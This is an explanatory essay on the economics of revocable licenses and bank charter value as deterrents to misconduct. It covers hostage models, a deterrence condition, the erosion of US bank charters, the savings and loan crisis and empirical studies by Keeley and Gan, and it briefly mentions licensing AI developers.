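# Charter Value and Revocable Licenses as Hostages for Good Conduct

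## How a license can serve as a hostage

A license is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Governments require one of doctors, taxi drivers, casino operators and banks (a bank's license is called a charter). Licensing is usually justified as a way to keep out the unfit, since an examiner checks training, character or capital before granting a license. Economists have pointed out that a license can also affect how its holder behaves afterward. Where the state limits the number of licenses or makes them hard to get, holders tend to earn more than they could in their next best line of work. This yearly excess is the license premium, and the present value of all future premiums is the license's franchise value, or charter value for a bank. A holder who counts on those premiums has a reason to behave, because the regulator can revoke the license, which means withdrawing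 it permanently. Economists have used this idea to explain why some banks took more risk once their charters lost value, and how a medical license might keep doctors careful. The idea now bears on whether governments should license the companies that develop advanced AI.

This use of "hostage" comes from the economics of contracts between firms. In *Credible Commitments*, Oliver Williamson (1983) asked how trading partners can rely on each other when courts enforce promises slowly, expensively or badly. Rulers once secured their promises by handing over a relative. Williamson argued that a business does the equivalent when it arranges to lose something valuable if it breaks its word. He also argued that economists had neglected such commitments and focused on the threats rivals make against each other.

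Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, illustrated the idea with a supplier who makes a part to order. The cheaper method requires tooling that has no other use, and the buyer may cancel after the supplier has paid for the tooling. To use invented numbers, suppose the tooling costs $10 and each part costs another $30 to make. The buyer learns only later what the part is worth to it, with every value from nothing to $100 equally likely. If cancelling is free, the supplier must charge $50 to break even. The buyer then cancels whenever the part is worth less than $50 to it, which is half the time, so a part worth $45 goes unmade even though it would cost only $30 to make. Now suppose the buyer pledges something worth $10, which passes to the supplier on cancellation. The supplier can break even at $40, and the buyer takes delivery whenever the part is worth more than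 the $30 it costs to make. Buyers in this model offer hostages voluntarily because they get a better price.

Franchising comes closer to licensing. A restaurant on a highway serves travelers who will never return to that outlet but who judge the whole chain by it, so its owner can save money on quality while the other outlets bear most of the damage. Williamson discusses one remedy, in which the chain makes the owner build on land rented from the chain on a short lease. An owner whom the chain expels then loses the building too. Williamson adds that expulsion deters only those who take a capital loss from it, and this condition matters for every license. Expulsion does not deter a cheat who can sell the outlet to the highest bidder when leaving. Where the investment consists of know-how, the chain must also keep the cheat from coming back as an owner, adviser or employee.

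### Future earnings as the penalty

A hostage of this kind can be income that the holder has not yet earned. Gary Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied this idea to police officers and other enforcers who might take bribes. The state pays them more than they could earn elsewhere and dismisses those it catches. In the version Ben Olken taught at MIT (*Corruption Lecture*, 2017), the extra pay must at least equal the bribe multiplied by (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance of detection. For a bribe of $1,000, the premium must be at least $4,000 if the chance of detection is one in five, and $1,000 if it is one in two. Because the premium makes the job valuable, Becker and Stigler suggested selling it. The recruit pays an entry fee equal to the premium, so he earns only the market wage overall but still has the premium to lose. In theory,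 the state could then spend almost nothing on detection and make up the difference with a larger premium. Olken notes, however, that high entry fees tempt the state to fire people without cause.

Benjamin Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, apply the argument to firms and their customers. They assume that no court enforces promises about quality and that a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. Losing customers doesn't deter cheating if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because the firm would earn nothing extra from future sales. The firm keeps its promise only if the price is far enough above its recoverable costs that the discounted stream of future premiums is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that customers pay.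 They argue that when the premium attracts new competitors, firms spend it on things that are worthless outside the business, such as a costly sign or a brand name. Owners then earn only a normal return, but the hostage remains in place. Similarly, a license holder who paid full price may be no richer than anyone else and still have a great deal to lose.

Carl Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, study employees whose work a boss can check only occasionally. Dismissal does not punish a worker who can immediately get an identical job. One firm can make it a penalty by paying above the going wage. If every firm does the same, that advantage disappears, but higher wages also reduce the number of jobs, so a dismissed worker has to wait for another. Workers will not shirk if the chance of being caught, times the difference in lifetime value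 between having the job and being out of work, is at least as large as the effort saved by shirking. The wage needed to meet this condition rises when detection is less likely, when workers discount the future more heavily, when they expect to leave soon for other reasons, and when new jobs are easy to find. Each of these factors has a counterpart in licensing.

### The deterrence condition

All three models compare a gain now with a loss later that may or may not arrive. For a license the comparison can be written in one line. Misconduct is deterred when

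G < d × c × L

G is the holder's gain from the misconduct, d is the chance of detection, c is the chance that the regulator then revokes the license, and L is the holder's loss from revocation. If the premium is the same every year and the holder expects to keep the license indefinitely, L is the yearly premium divided by the discount rate, the rate at which the holder marks down money that arrives a year later.

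If a license brings in $10 million a year more than the next best business and the discount rate is 10 percent, L is $100 million. If the chance of detection is 0.2 and the chance of revocation after detection is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $10 million. The holder will pass up a scheme worth $9 million and go ahead with one worth $12 million. If new competitors cut the premium in half, the expected loss drops to $5 million, and schemes worth between $5 million and $10 million become profitable even though the rules, inspectors and penalties have not changed.

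The holder's time horizon matters even more. Someone who expects to be gone in a year has only one premium left to lose, worth about $9 million today, and the expected loss is about $0.9 million. If the holder instead has a 10 percent chance each year of leaving the trade for unrelated reasons, that chance adds to the discount rate, so L is $10 million divided by 0.2, or $50 million. It therefore also matters whose loss L is, since a company may expect to keep its license for fifty years while the executive who decides whether to cut a corner plans to retire next spring. An uncertain end date does much less harm than a known one. Klein and Leffler found that if everyone knows which period will be the last, no premium is high enough to secure good quality in that period, and people then expect cheating in each earlier period, back to the first.

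The condition is rough because it assumes that the holder cares only about expected money and keeps the gain even when caught. If the authorities confiscate the gain on detection, a smaller L is enough, as in Becker and Stigler's model of a bribed officer. The condition also covers misconduct that continues year after year, if G is the yearly gain and d is the yearly chance of detection.

### How a license differs from a bond and a fine

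A regulator could create the same deterrent by having each firm deposit $100 million and forfeit it on conviction. Shapiro and Stiglitz explain that employers seldom require such deposits from workers because most workers do not have the money and the employer would be tempted to allege shirking in order to keep the deposit. Borrowing the deposit does not help much, since a borrower who can go bankrupt is risking the lender's money. A license avoids the shortage of cash because the firm stakes future income instead of money it already has.

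A court can collect no more in fines than the offender owns, so a fine of $100 million deters a firm with $20 million in assets no more than a fine of $20 million does. If the firm's license is worth $100 million, revocation can cost it the full amount, most of which never appeared on its balance sheet. That makes a license attractive as a hostage where the possible harm is large relative to the firm.

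The drawback is that customers pay the premium. With the figures above, discouraging a scheme worth $10 million to the holder takes a premium of $10 million a year for as long as the license lasts. That cost is well worth paying if the scheme would do $500 million of damage to other people, but it makes no sense if the scheme would only transfer $10 million from one party to another. Better enforcement reduces the premium needed, and doubling either d or c would cut it to $5 million.

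Enforcement and premiums are therefore substitutes. Firms spend heavily on catching dishonest employees, even though very rare inspections backed by an enormous penalty might seem cheaper. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) concluded that the likeliest reasons are legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishment does to morale. Regulators face similar constraints because they also answer to courts and public opinion. The economist MacLeod, reviewing the literature, argues that neither the Klein and Leffler premium mechanism nor the Shapiro and Stiglitz one is generally the most efficient way to enforce an incomplete contract, and that performance pay or better courts can often work better.

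### Four questions to ask of any license

L depends on how much more the license is worth to its holder than the next best alternative. A profitable firm that could earn the same in an unlicensed trade has no franchise value. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, call the equivalent for an employee a trust fund, meaning what the worker forfeits if dismissed for shirking. They show that pay that rises with seniority is an imperfect substitute for a bond posted at the start. A recruit on the first day has built up little to forfeit. A premium that begins on the first day avoids this weakness.

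A premium does nothing if d, the probability of detecting misconduct, is zero, and it adds little if inspectors already catch nearly everything. A study of hospitals in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, which Olken describes, fits this pattern. During a crackdown on corruption that began in 1996, the prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15 percent while monitoring was most intense. Procurement officers' pay had no measurable effect on these prices during that period. Later, when monitoring had slackened but not stopped, better-paid officers bought supplies at lower prices.

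Detecting misconduct does not ensure that a regulator will revoke a license. Olken's experiment in Indonesia shows how far apart detection and punishment can be. Olken raised the chance that government auditors would inspect a village's road project from 4 percent to certainty. The share of road spending that could not be accounted for fell from about 28 percent to about 19 percent, a real improvement but still a lot of missing money for people who knew an auditor was coming. The auditors found fault in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but mostly with paperwork, such as missing receipts, which rarely proves theft. In the terms used here, d had risen to one but c had stayed low. Officials also adapted, and their relatives were more likely to get paid work on the project in audited villages. With licenses, revocation may itself hurt the regulator, or the public that depends on the service,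 so the holder may reasonably discount the threat.

Revocation is a weaker threat if the holder can come back. Klein and Leffler's argument depends heavily on the assumption that a cheating firm cannot reopen under a new name. If the firm in the example can return after a year, through a new company or a more accommodating regulator, revocation costs it about $9 million instead of $100 million. The possibility of re-entry is easy to miss because the license looks as valuable as ever.

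### The temptation to seize the hostage

A regulator may do too little, but Williamson was at least as worried about the opposite danger, that whoever holds a hostage may prefer to keep it. A supplier can claim to have bought expensive tooling, spend less than it said, provoke a breach or find a technicality, and keep the buyer's pledge. Buyers who foresee this will pledge less or ask for better terms, which reduces the hostage's benefit. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one abroad as a sign of good faith. He should send the plainer one, because the other court will be less eager to keep her. This advice holds only where the pledge serves to show what sort of person is making it. If the hostage also has to compensate the injured party, it must be worth something to that party, which again gives the holder a reason to keep it.

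Most revoked licenses resemble the plain daughter. The regulator cannot drive the taxi or run the bank, and gains nothing from holding the paper. There are exceptions, though. A state that auctions licenses can sell the same one again, officials may favor a competitor, and a government may want some unrelated concession and find that the license is a convenient way to get it. Each of these weakens deterrence, because what restrains the holder is the difference between the risk it runs by cheating and the risk it runs by behaving. In the example, cheating carried a 10 percent chance of revocation. If an honest holder faces a 5 percent chance of losing the license anyway, cheating adds only five points, and the expected loss that it brings falls from $10 million to $5 million. (It falls somewhat further in fact, since an insecure license is also worth less.)

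Williamson's remedies for this kind of abuse include putting a knowledgeable third party, such as an arbitrator, between the two sides. For a license, that usually means a hearing, an appeal and a court that can overrule the regulator. These protections make a valuable license safer for an honest holder. They also take time and sometimes let an offender keep the license, which lowers c, so a licensing system has to trade off the safety of honest holders against a higher c.

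## American banks and savings institutions lose their protected markets, 1950s to 1980s

Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, guaranteeing that depositors would get their money back if their bank failed. The system worked well for almost fifty years, but in the early 1980s banks began to fail in numbers not seen since the Depression. Savings institutions, which take deposits and lend mainly for housing, did even worse. The guarantee had given banks a reason to take risks all along, so Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why the trouble hadn't come sooner. Keeley argued that bank charters had once been valuable enough to keep their owners careful, and that new competition had made them much less valuable.

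### What made a charter valuable

A bank needs a charter from a state or the federal government. Kroszner and Strahan (2014), in *Regulation and Deregulation of the US Banking Industry*, trace the limits on bank expansion to the way states once raised money. In the early nineteenth century, states sold charters, owned bank shares and taxed banks, which brought in more than a tenth of all revenue in a dozen states. Banks from other states paid no charter fees, so states kept them out. Legislatures also confined a bank's branches to its own city or county, and some passed "unit banking" laws that forbade branches altogether. These limits created local monopolies whose profits the state could share.

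A 1927 act confirmed that states could restrict the branches of federally chartered banks as well as state-chartered ones. Some banks got around state lines by setting up holding companies, firms that own several separately chartered banks, until Congress closed that route in 1956. In 1970 only twelve states let a bank open branches anywhere within their borders. Until the early 1990s, Illinois barred banks from opening a branch within a set number of feet of a competitor's main office.

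Ceilings on deposit interest also protected banks from each other. The Banking Act of 1933 capped the rates that banks could pay savers, under a rule known as Regulation Q. Banks fund their loans with deposits, and the cap stopped them from bidding up deposit rates. A bank that lent at 6 percent and paid its savers 3 percent could keep the difference without worrying that a competitor would offer savers 4 percent.

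Deposit insurance also added to the charter's value. An insured bank can borrow from the public at a low interest rate even if it is a bad risk, and at the time every bank paid the same premium rate for the insurance. Congress raised the amount covered from $5,000 per depositor in 1934 to $10,000 in 1950, $40,000 in 1974 and $100,000 in 1980. Small banks supported each increase, and large banks opposed it.

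Thomson's *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares* lists five sources of charter value for savings institutions. Long relationships with customers make them cheaper to serve, and expertise in a particular market brings future business. Laws against branching produced monopoly profits, and membership in the Federal Home Loan Bank system gave access to loans at subsidized rates. The fifth source is the deposit guarantee. Owners who want to keep the first four have a reason to avoid failure, but the guarantee is worth most to an institution that is likely to fail.

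### How the protection wore away

Inflation led to the end of the interest ceilings. Regulation Q capped the nominal interest rate on deposits, and after the oil shock of 1973 prices rose faster than the ceiling allowed savings to grow. Savers turned to alternatives that paid market rates, including money-market funds and new products such as Merrill Lynch's Cash Management Account, which worked much like a checking account. Banks that could not raise their rates competed with advertising, extra branches and free toasters, which used up part of the profit that the ceiling was protecting. Once outsiders were paying market rates, the industry stopped supporting the ceilings, and an act of 1980 phased them out.

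Branching limits disappeared more slowly. Kroszner and Strahan argue that the automated teller machine, which arrived in the early 1970s, made a local bank's geographic protection less valuable, so small banks had less reason to fight for it. Thirty-eight states relaxed their branching laws between 1970 and 1994. In 1978 Maine offered to admit bank holding companies from any state that would admit Maine's. No state took up the offer until Alaska and New York passed similar laws in 1982, but by 1992 every state except Hawaii had passed one. Regulators also became more willing to grant new charters.

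The 1980 act that phased out the ceilings on deposit interest also raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000. By the end of this period, banks earned smaller profits from protected markets and could borrow more on the government's credit.

### Why an insured bank is tempted to gamble

Lenders normally charge risky borrowers more, but insured depositors have no reason to ask a risky bank for more, because the insurer will repay them if the bank fails. The bank's owners keep the profit if a risky loan succeeds, and if it fails badly enough, the insurer covers the loss beyond the owners' stake. This is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. Legislators in 1933 knew about the danger. Eight states had set up deposit insurance schemes between 1907 and 1917, and all eight collapsed in the 1920s because, as Kroszner and Strahan recount,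 member banks took excessive risks.

Suppose a bank has assets of $102 and owes depositors $100, so the owners' stake is $2. It can hold safe assets, or it can make a bet that adds $10 or loses $10 with equal chances. If the bet wins, the owners have $12. If it loses, the bank has $92 and owes $100, the insurer makes up the missing $8, and the owners get nothing. On average the bet leaves the owners with $6, three times what they would have with safe assets, although it creates no wealth.

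Marcus (1984) pointed out in *Deregulation and bank financial policy* that this reasoning leaves out the charter, which the owners also lose when the bank fails. If the charter in the example is worth $20, playing safe leaves the owners with $22. The bet leaves them with $32 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $16, so they play safe. If the charter is worth only $5, playing safe leaves them with $7 and the bet with an average of $8.50, so they take the bet. The two choices are equal on average when the charter is worth $8.

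Marcus also found that owners could go to either extreme of risk. In the example, a bet of $2 or less cannot make the bank fail, so the charter is safe, but the owners gain nothing on average. A slightly larger bet creates a one-half chance of losing the charter and brings almost no gain. Betting still more does not raise that chance, and each extra dollar adds to what the owners win while the insurer pays for what they lose. So they will either keep the bet small enough for the bank to survive a loss or make it as large as they can. Marcus concluded that the risky extreme becomes more likely as charters lose value, and warned that by easing entry into banking, deregulation could cause more insolvencies unless other policies offset the effect.

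Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, worked through Marcus's formula numerically and found a threshold of capital (the owners' own money in the bank) below which owners gain by reducing capital further. A more valuable charter lowers that threshold. When capital is ample, failure is so unlikely that the charter adds little to the owners' caution.

Suppose the bank in the example has already lost money and has assets of $98 against deposits of $100. If it plays safe, it is sure to fail, and the owners get nothing however valuable the charter is. If it makes the $10 bet, it has a one-half chance of ending with $108 and keeping its charter. With $8 left after deposits and a charter worth $20, the owners would then have $28, so the bet is worth $14 to them on average. A valuable charter therefore gives an insolvent bank more reason to gamble, although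 it discourages a solvent bank from doing so.

### The no-gambling condition

The examples so far cover a single bet. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000), modeled a bank that faces the same choice every year. It takes deposits, pays interest on them and invests the money in either a safe asset or a gamble. The gamble pays more than the safe asset if it succeeds but less on average. During the year, the regulator cannot see which asset the bank has chosen. At the end of the year, it inspects the books and revokes the charter of any bank that cannot repay its depositors.

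Let the safe asset return α for each dollar invested, and let the gamble return γ with probability θ and otherwise nothing. Depositors receive r, and δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. Leave the owners' capital at zero for now. A safe bank earns α − r per dollar of deposits every year, so its charter is worth

V = (α − r) / (1 − δ)

If the bank gambles this year, it earns γ − r with probability θ, which averages θ(γ − r). It also keeps its charter only with probability θ. A bank that gambles for one year and then goes back to safe lending therefore has θ(γ − r) + θδV, against (α − r) + δV if it had played safe throughout. Gambling does not pay if the second amount is at least as large as the first, and rearranging gives

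θ(γ − r) − (α − r) ≤ (1 − θ) × δV

The left side is what the bank gains this year by gambling, and the right side is the chance that the gamble fails multiplied by the discounted value of the charter.

Suppose that the safe asset returns 1.06, the gamble returns 1.12 with probability 0.9, and the discount factor is 0.95. If deposits cost 1.04, a safe bank earns 0.02 per dollar and a gambling bank earns 0.9 × 0.08, or 0.072, so the gain from gambling is 0.052. The charter is worth 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.40, which is 0.38 when discounted by a year. A gambling bank has a one-tenth chance of losing it, so the expected loss is 0.038, and the bank gambles because the gain is larger. If a ceiling holds deposit rates to 1.03, the gain is 0.051 and the expected loss is 0.057, so the bank plays safe. The table gives the same calculation per $100 of deposits at four deposit rates.

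| Interest paid to depositors | Yearly profit if safe | Average yearly profit if gambling | Gain from gambling | Expected loss of charter | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3.00 | $8.10 | $5.10 | $5.70 | Safe |
| 3.3% | $2.70 | $7.83 | $5.13 | $5.13 | Indifferent |
| 4% | $2.00 | $7.20 | $5.20 | $3.80 | Gamble |
| 6% | $0 | $5.40 | $5.40 | $0 | Gamble |

The gain from gambling barely changes from row to row. Competition for deposits matters here because it reduces the value of the charter, which is worthless at a deposit rate of 6 percent, where depositors receive the whole return on the safe asset. The example ignores salaries and buildings, so its charters are worth far more than real ones. Only the owners benefit from the gambles. With deposits at 4 percent, the insurer pays out $104 one time in ten, or $10.40 on average for every $100 of deposits, while the owners gain $5.20.

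This is the deterrence condition from the previous section, with the failure of the gamble in place of detection. The chance of failure is one in ten, and revocation after failure is certain. Deterrence depends heavily on that certainty. If the regulator closed only half of the failed banks and left the others in their owners' hands, the expected loss at a 3 percent deposit rate would fall from $5.70 to $2.85, and the bank would gamble despite the ceiling. The expected loss also depends on the owners' patience. With a discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.95, it is only $2.70 at a 3 percent deposit rate.

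Banks left to themselves bid deposit rates above the prudent level. A bank that plans to gamble earns more on each deposit than a careful one, so it can offer savers a slightly higher rate and take deposits from its rivals. Hellmann and colleagues show that a ceiling is therefore useful even when it is higher than the rate careful banks pay, because it restricts only banks trying to grow by gambling. They suggest setting the ceiling at a fixed margin above the government bond yield, which would have avoided Regulation Q's trouble with inflation.

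Hellmann and colleagues also ask whether capital requirements could do the same job, and find that they have two opposing effects. Capital gives the owners more to lose this year, but it is expensive, so it lowers the future profits that make up the charter's value. If owners are patient enough, the loss of charter value outweighs the benefit. In the basic model, some combination of a ceiling on deposit rates and a lower capital requirement always does better than a capital requirement alone.

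A ceiling on deposit rates protects the profits of existing banks, and those profits attract new ones. If entry is cheap, newcomers will compete the profits away through branches and services until a charter is no longer worth protecting. Hellmann and colleagues propose a license fee that raises the total cost of entry to the value of the charter. The fee would work like Becker and Stigler's entry fee for police recruits.

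A ceiling on deposit rates reduces the interest savers earn. Hellmann and colleagues assume in their model that savers can put their money only in bank deposits, but they concede that in a rich country a binding ceiling is likely to drive savers elsewhere, as it did in the 1970s.

### Keeley's test

Keeley tested the hypothesis that competition reduced the value of bank charters, and that banks with less valuable charters then raised their risk of default by choosing riskier assets and holding less capital. A working paper of the same title, Keeley (1988), describes the data, which cover 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986.

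Charter value does not appear in a bank's accounts, so Keeley estimated it with Tobin's q, the market value of a firm divided by the replacement or book value of its assets. Furlong and Kwan explain that Keeley's version adds the stock market value of the bank's shares to the book value of its debts and divides the total by the book value of its assets. Suppose a bank has assets with a book value of $100 and owes $94, which leaves $6 of book equity. If investors value the shares at $9, q is (9 + 94) / 100, or 1.03, and the extra $3 is an estimate of what the charter is worth. Small changes in q are large changes for the owners, since a fall from 1.03 to 1.00 cuts the value of their shares by a third.

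State branching laws serve as a gauge of competition because states relaxed them in different years, so a bank's exposure to new rivals depended partly on its location. Average q among the large holding companies fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. Banks whose charters had lost value held less capital. Keeley also found that banks with less capital paid higher interest on large certificates of deposit. These deposits exceed the insured limit, so their holders can lose money if the bank fails and have reason to demand higher rates from a risky one.

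This fits the theory well, and the interest rates are good evidence that depositors with money at stake thought the thinly capitalized banks were riskier. The link from competition to charter value is harder to establish, because q also reflects many of the other changes that affected American banks between 1970 and 1986.

### What q may measure besides protected profits

Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, breaks the market value of a bank's assets into four parts: their book value, the extra profit on existing loans, the value of future profitable opportunities, and the value of the deposit guarantee. Franchise value is the sum of the second and third. A high q may therefore reflect the guarantee rather than franchise value, and the guarantee is worth most to banks that take large risks. Using q to measure charter value probably works against Keeley's finding,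 because it overstates the charter value of the banks that should have little of it under the theory.

Thomson's study of 43 publicly traded savings institutions suggests that the guarantee can be a large part of the total. Thomson compared the market value of each institution's shares with its book equity for ten quarters from 1984 to mid-1986, and treated the part of share value that book equity could not explain as the value of the charter. The charter accounted for between 10 and 35 percent of average share value, though in half of the quarters the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Its share was largest when the institutions were weakest and investors paid the least for each dollar of book equity. If the charter's value had come from good business prospects, its share should have been smallest then, so Thomson concluded that much of the value came from the insurer's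 support.

Rising interest rates also lower q, even without new competitors. A loan made earlier at a low fixed rate loses market value, but the bank can keep it on its books at the original amount. Rates rose a great deal during the years that Keeley studied. The distortion is smaller for commercial banks than for savings institutions, which held far more long-term mortgages, but it lowers q, as the hypothesis predicts competition would.

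A bank may have a high q simply because it is well run. Furlong and Kwan studied 626 bank holding companies from 1986 to 2003 and found that size and operating efficiency were the main determinants of charter value, which they measured by the ratio of the market value of a bank's equity to its book value. This finding is an objection to attributing changes in q to changes in legal protection. It is still consistent with the idea that charter value restrains risk, because the owners of an efficient bank also have something to lose.

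The remaining difficulty is that cause and effect may run backward. Bad loans reduce a bank's earnings and share price, and therefore its q. They also use up its capital and alarm its large depositors. A bank that made poor loans for reasons unrelated to competition would have a low q, thin capital and expensive funding. Gan raises this problem about studies that measure risk by loans that have already gone bad or by swings in share prices, which managers do not fully control. A better test would measure risk by something managers choose themselves, and would use an event that banks did not cause.

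### Gambling for resurrection

Unlike the large banks in Keeley's sample, savings institutions made home loans at fixed rates for decades and financed them with deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice. When market interest rates climbed in the 1970s, the cost of deposits rose but the income from old mortgages did not. Kane (1981), in *Reregulation, Savings and Loan Diversification and the Flow of Housing Finance*, tracked how inflation reduced the value of their mortgages between 1965 and 1979. Kane argued, against the usual view, that the ceilings on deposit interest had given the industry only minor and temporary help. If so, the loss of the ceilings did not cause the industry's ruin.

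By the early 1980s many savings institutions owed more than their mortgages would have sold for, but accounting rules let them carry the mortgages at face value until they sold them. Hellmann and colleagues assume that the regulator closes every bank in this position. In practice, regulators mostly left them open, and a history from the Cato Institute reports that hundreds of insolvent institutions kept operating. Closing an institution meant paying its depositors, and the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured them, did not have enough money to do this for the whole industry. Thomson cites research showing that the FSLIC's ability to close insolvent institutions depended directly on the financial condition of its insurance fund, and also lists political and legal obstacles, poor information and a shortage of staff among the constraints.

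An insolvent bank that remains open, such as one with $98 of assets and $100 of deposits, cannot save itself through safe lending, but a large bet might save it. If the bet fails, the deposit insurer pays. Economists use the term "gambling for resurrection" for risky bets by a firm so close to failure that it has little left to lose.

The shares of Beverly Hills Savings and Loan, in California, show what this chance was worth. At the end of March 1985, about a month before federal regulators took over its management, its liabilities exceeded its assets by $58 million on its own books, but its shares were still worth $19 million on the stock market. Thomson thinks it unlikely that the books hid gains on old mortgages, because the reported shortfall grew to $540 million by June 1986 even though interest rates fell, which should have raised the value of those mortgages. Investors were paying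 for the possibility that the institution would recover, and the insurer would bear the cost if it did not.

In 1982 Congress made it possible for federally chartered savings institutions to take larger risks by giving them wider powers to invest outside home lending, including in real estate itself. The $100,000 insurance limit also made it easy for brokers to collect savings nationwide and place them wherever the rate was highest. Hellmann and colleagues put the eventual losses at $180 billion, or 3.2 percent of a year's national output. Some of the losses came from fraud. Hellmann and colleagues mention a related account by Akerlof and Romer in which managers strip money out of an institution, for example through loans to insiders, and do not care whether it survives. The FSLIC itself became insolvent, and Congress abolished it in 1989.

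The savings and loan crisis is strong evidence that owners with nothing to lose take risks at the insurer's expense. It is weaker evidence that competition left them with nothing to lose, because rising interest rates had caused much of the damage before they began taking those risks. Separating the effects of competition and interest rates requires comparing institutions that suffered the same rate shock but had previously faced different amounts of competition.

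### Texas in the 1980s

Gan found such a comparison in Texas, where no individual institution caused the downturn of the mid-1980s. The state's economy depended on oil, and the oil boom had fed a building boom. Oil prices began to slide in 1985 and collapsed in 1986, when a federal tax law also made real estate a less attractive investment. Employment in the oil industry fell by 44 percent. Office buildings in the Southwest lost 30 percent of their value between 1985 and 1987, and house prices in Houston fell by more than 30 percent from their 1984 level. The average return on assets of Texas savings institutions fell from 0.22 percent in 1984 to -0.22 percent in 1986.

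With current profits gone, an institution had only its future business left to protect. Marcus's argument predicts that institutions expecting good profits later would cut their risk, while those expecting little would take large risks. Gan tested this on 259 Texas institutions, 187 of them in urban areas. Only five had publicly traded shares, so Gan could not use q and instead measured franchise value by profitability in 1984, before the crash. Gan also estimated how much of it came from a lack of local competitors. Savings institutions suit this test because they lent close to home and, unlike commercial banks, had few repeat borrowers, so their market power depended mainly on the number of local rivals.

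Institutions in towns with more competitors earned less. Gan's estimate for the urban sample implies that if a second savings institution entered a town with only one, the return on assets would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, a large drop compared with the average of 0.22 percent. Yet competition and the other factors in the equation explained only about 6 percent of the variation in profits among urban institutions. Gan also considered whether larger, more efficient firms might explain both high concentration and high profits. The data did not support this, because most institutions that were the only one in their town were small, and the larger ones did worse where competition was strong.

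Gan measured risk by two choices that managers made deliberately. The first was direct investment in real estate. A savings institution would form a partnership with a local developer, put in perhaps $1,000, and then lend the partnership the money to buy land and build. A small direct investment could therefore be a sign of much larger and riskier loans. The second was the share of funding from brokered deposits. In 1989 Texas institutions were paying up to 1.5 percentage points more for these deposits than the national average, and an institution that pays that much has to find investments that promise a high return.

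Both measures roughly doubled on average in Texas between 1984 and 1987 and changed little elsewhere. Direct real estate investment rose from 0.96 to 2.28 percent of assets in Texas, compared with 0.24 to 0.33 percent in the rest of the country. Brokered deposits rose from 3.96 to 7.68 percent in Texas and fell slightly elsewhere. Differences among institutions also grew. For brokered deposits, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles widened from about 12 to 24 percentage points. Almost all of these changes occurred in urban areas. Rural institutions, which had largely escaped the building boom, showed no clear change and serve as a rough check on the result.

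Gan then examined which institutions had raised their risk, scoring each 0 if it cut its risk, 1 if it raised it and 2 if it failed. Urban institutions with higher predicted franchise value scored lower. When risk was measured by real estate investment, an extra half percentage point of return on assets in 1984 went with a score about 0.12 lower, so the tendency had many exceptions. The relationship had the same sign when risk was measured by brokered deposits, but it was only marginally significant.

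The last test followed institutions from 1984 to 1989 and compared the crisis years, 1986 and 1987, with the others. It improves on Keeley's method because it looks only at how the relation between franchise value and risk changed, so any error in measuring franchise value cancels if it was about the same before and during the crash. For each extra percentage point of franchise value, real estate investment in the crisis years was lower by about 0.65 percent of assets, relative to the other years. The estimate for brokered deposits became significant only after Gan allowed for differences in how heavily the institutions had borrowed, and then only at the 10 percent level. Gan found no significant relation between the level of franchise value and the level of risk over the period as a whole. The restraint was modest and appeared when failure became a real possibility, as the theory predicts.

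Supervision in Texas was poor during this period. When the federal regulator moved its district office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, only three-quarters of the staff went with it, and regulators did not examine most institutions between 1983 and 1985. Federally chartered institutions, which were supposed to have the stricter supervisor, were more likely than state-chartered ones to increase their risk. Twenty-six of the 259 institutions failed between 1984 and 1987, including five of the fourteen with assets above $1 billion. Franchise value did not predict which ones failed, and Gan thinks this was probably because regulators were still keeping many insolvent institutions open.

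## Whether competition made banks riskier in other times and places

Gan's Texas study found that protected profits restrained risk modestly, in one state during one crash. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the wider evidence and called it "mixed". They also argued that the theory left out some effects of competition that make banks safer. Most earlier models covered competition for deposits and ignored competition for borrowers.

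### Cheaper loans and safer borrowers

In the model behind the no-gambling condition, the bank itself chooses between a safe asset and a gamble. A bank that lends to businesses has less control, because the borrower decides what to do with the money. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, set out the argument with an entrepreneur who borrows the whole cost of a project. The project pays S if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and projects with a higher S are less likely to succeed. The bank cannot see which project the entrepreneur picks. An entrepreneur who owes r expects to gain

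p(S) × (S − r)

where p(S) is the chance of success. Choosing a slightly higher S brings a larger payoff after a success, but puts at greater risk the S − r that the entrepreneur would have kept. A high loan rate leaves little to keep, so it pushes the entrepreneur toward riskier projects.

Suppose the entrepreneur borrows $100 and can choose a project that pays $120 with probability 0.95 or one that pays $130 with probability 0.5. At 6 percent interest the entrepreneur owes $106, and the expected gain is $13.30 from the safer project and $12 from the riskier one. At 15 percent the entrepreneur owes $115, the expected gains are $4.75 and $7.50, and the entrepreneur switches to the riskier project. A bank with insured deposits may still prefer to charge 15 percent. If it owes its depositors $104, at that rate it makes $11 half the time, or $5.50 on average, compared with $1.90 at 6 percent,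 and the insurer pays the depositors when the loan fails.

In the model, additional banks increase the supply of loans, which lowers loan rates and leads entrepreneurs to choose safer projects. Once there are enough banks, each new one reduces both the profit per bank and the risk of failure, whereas Keeley's argument predicts that risk rises as profits fall.

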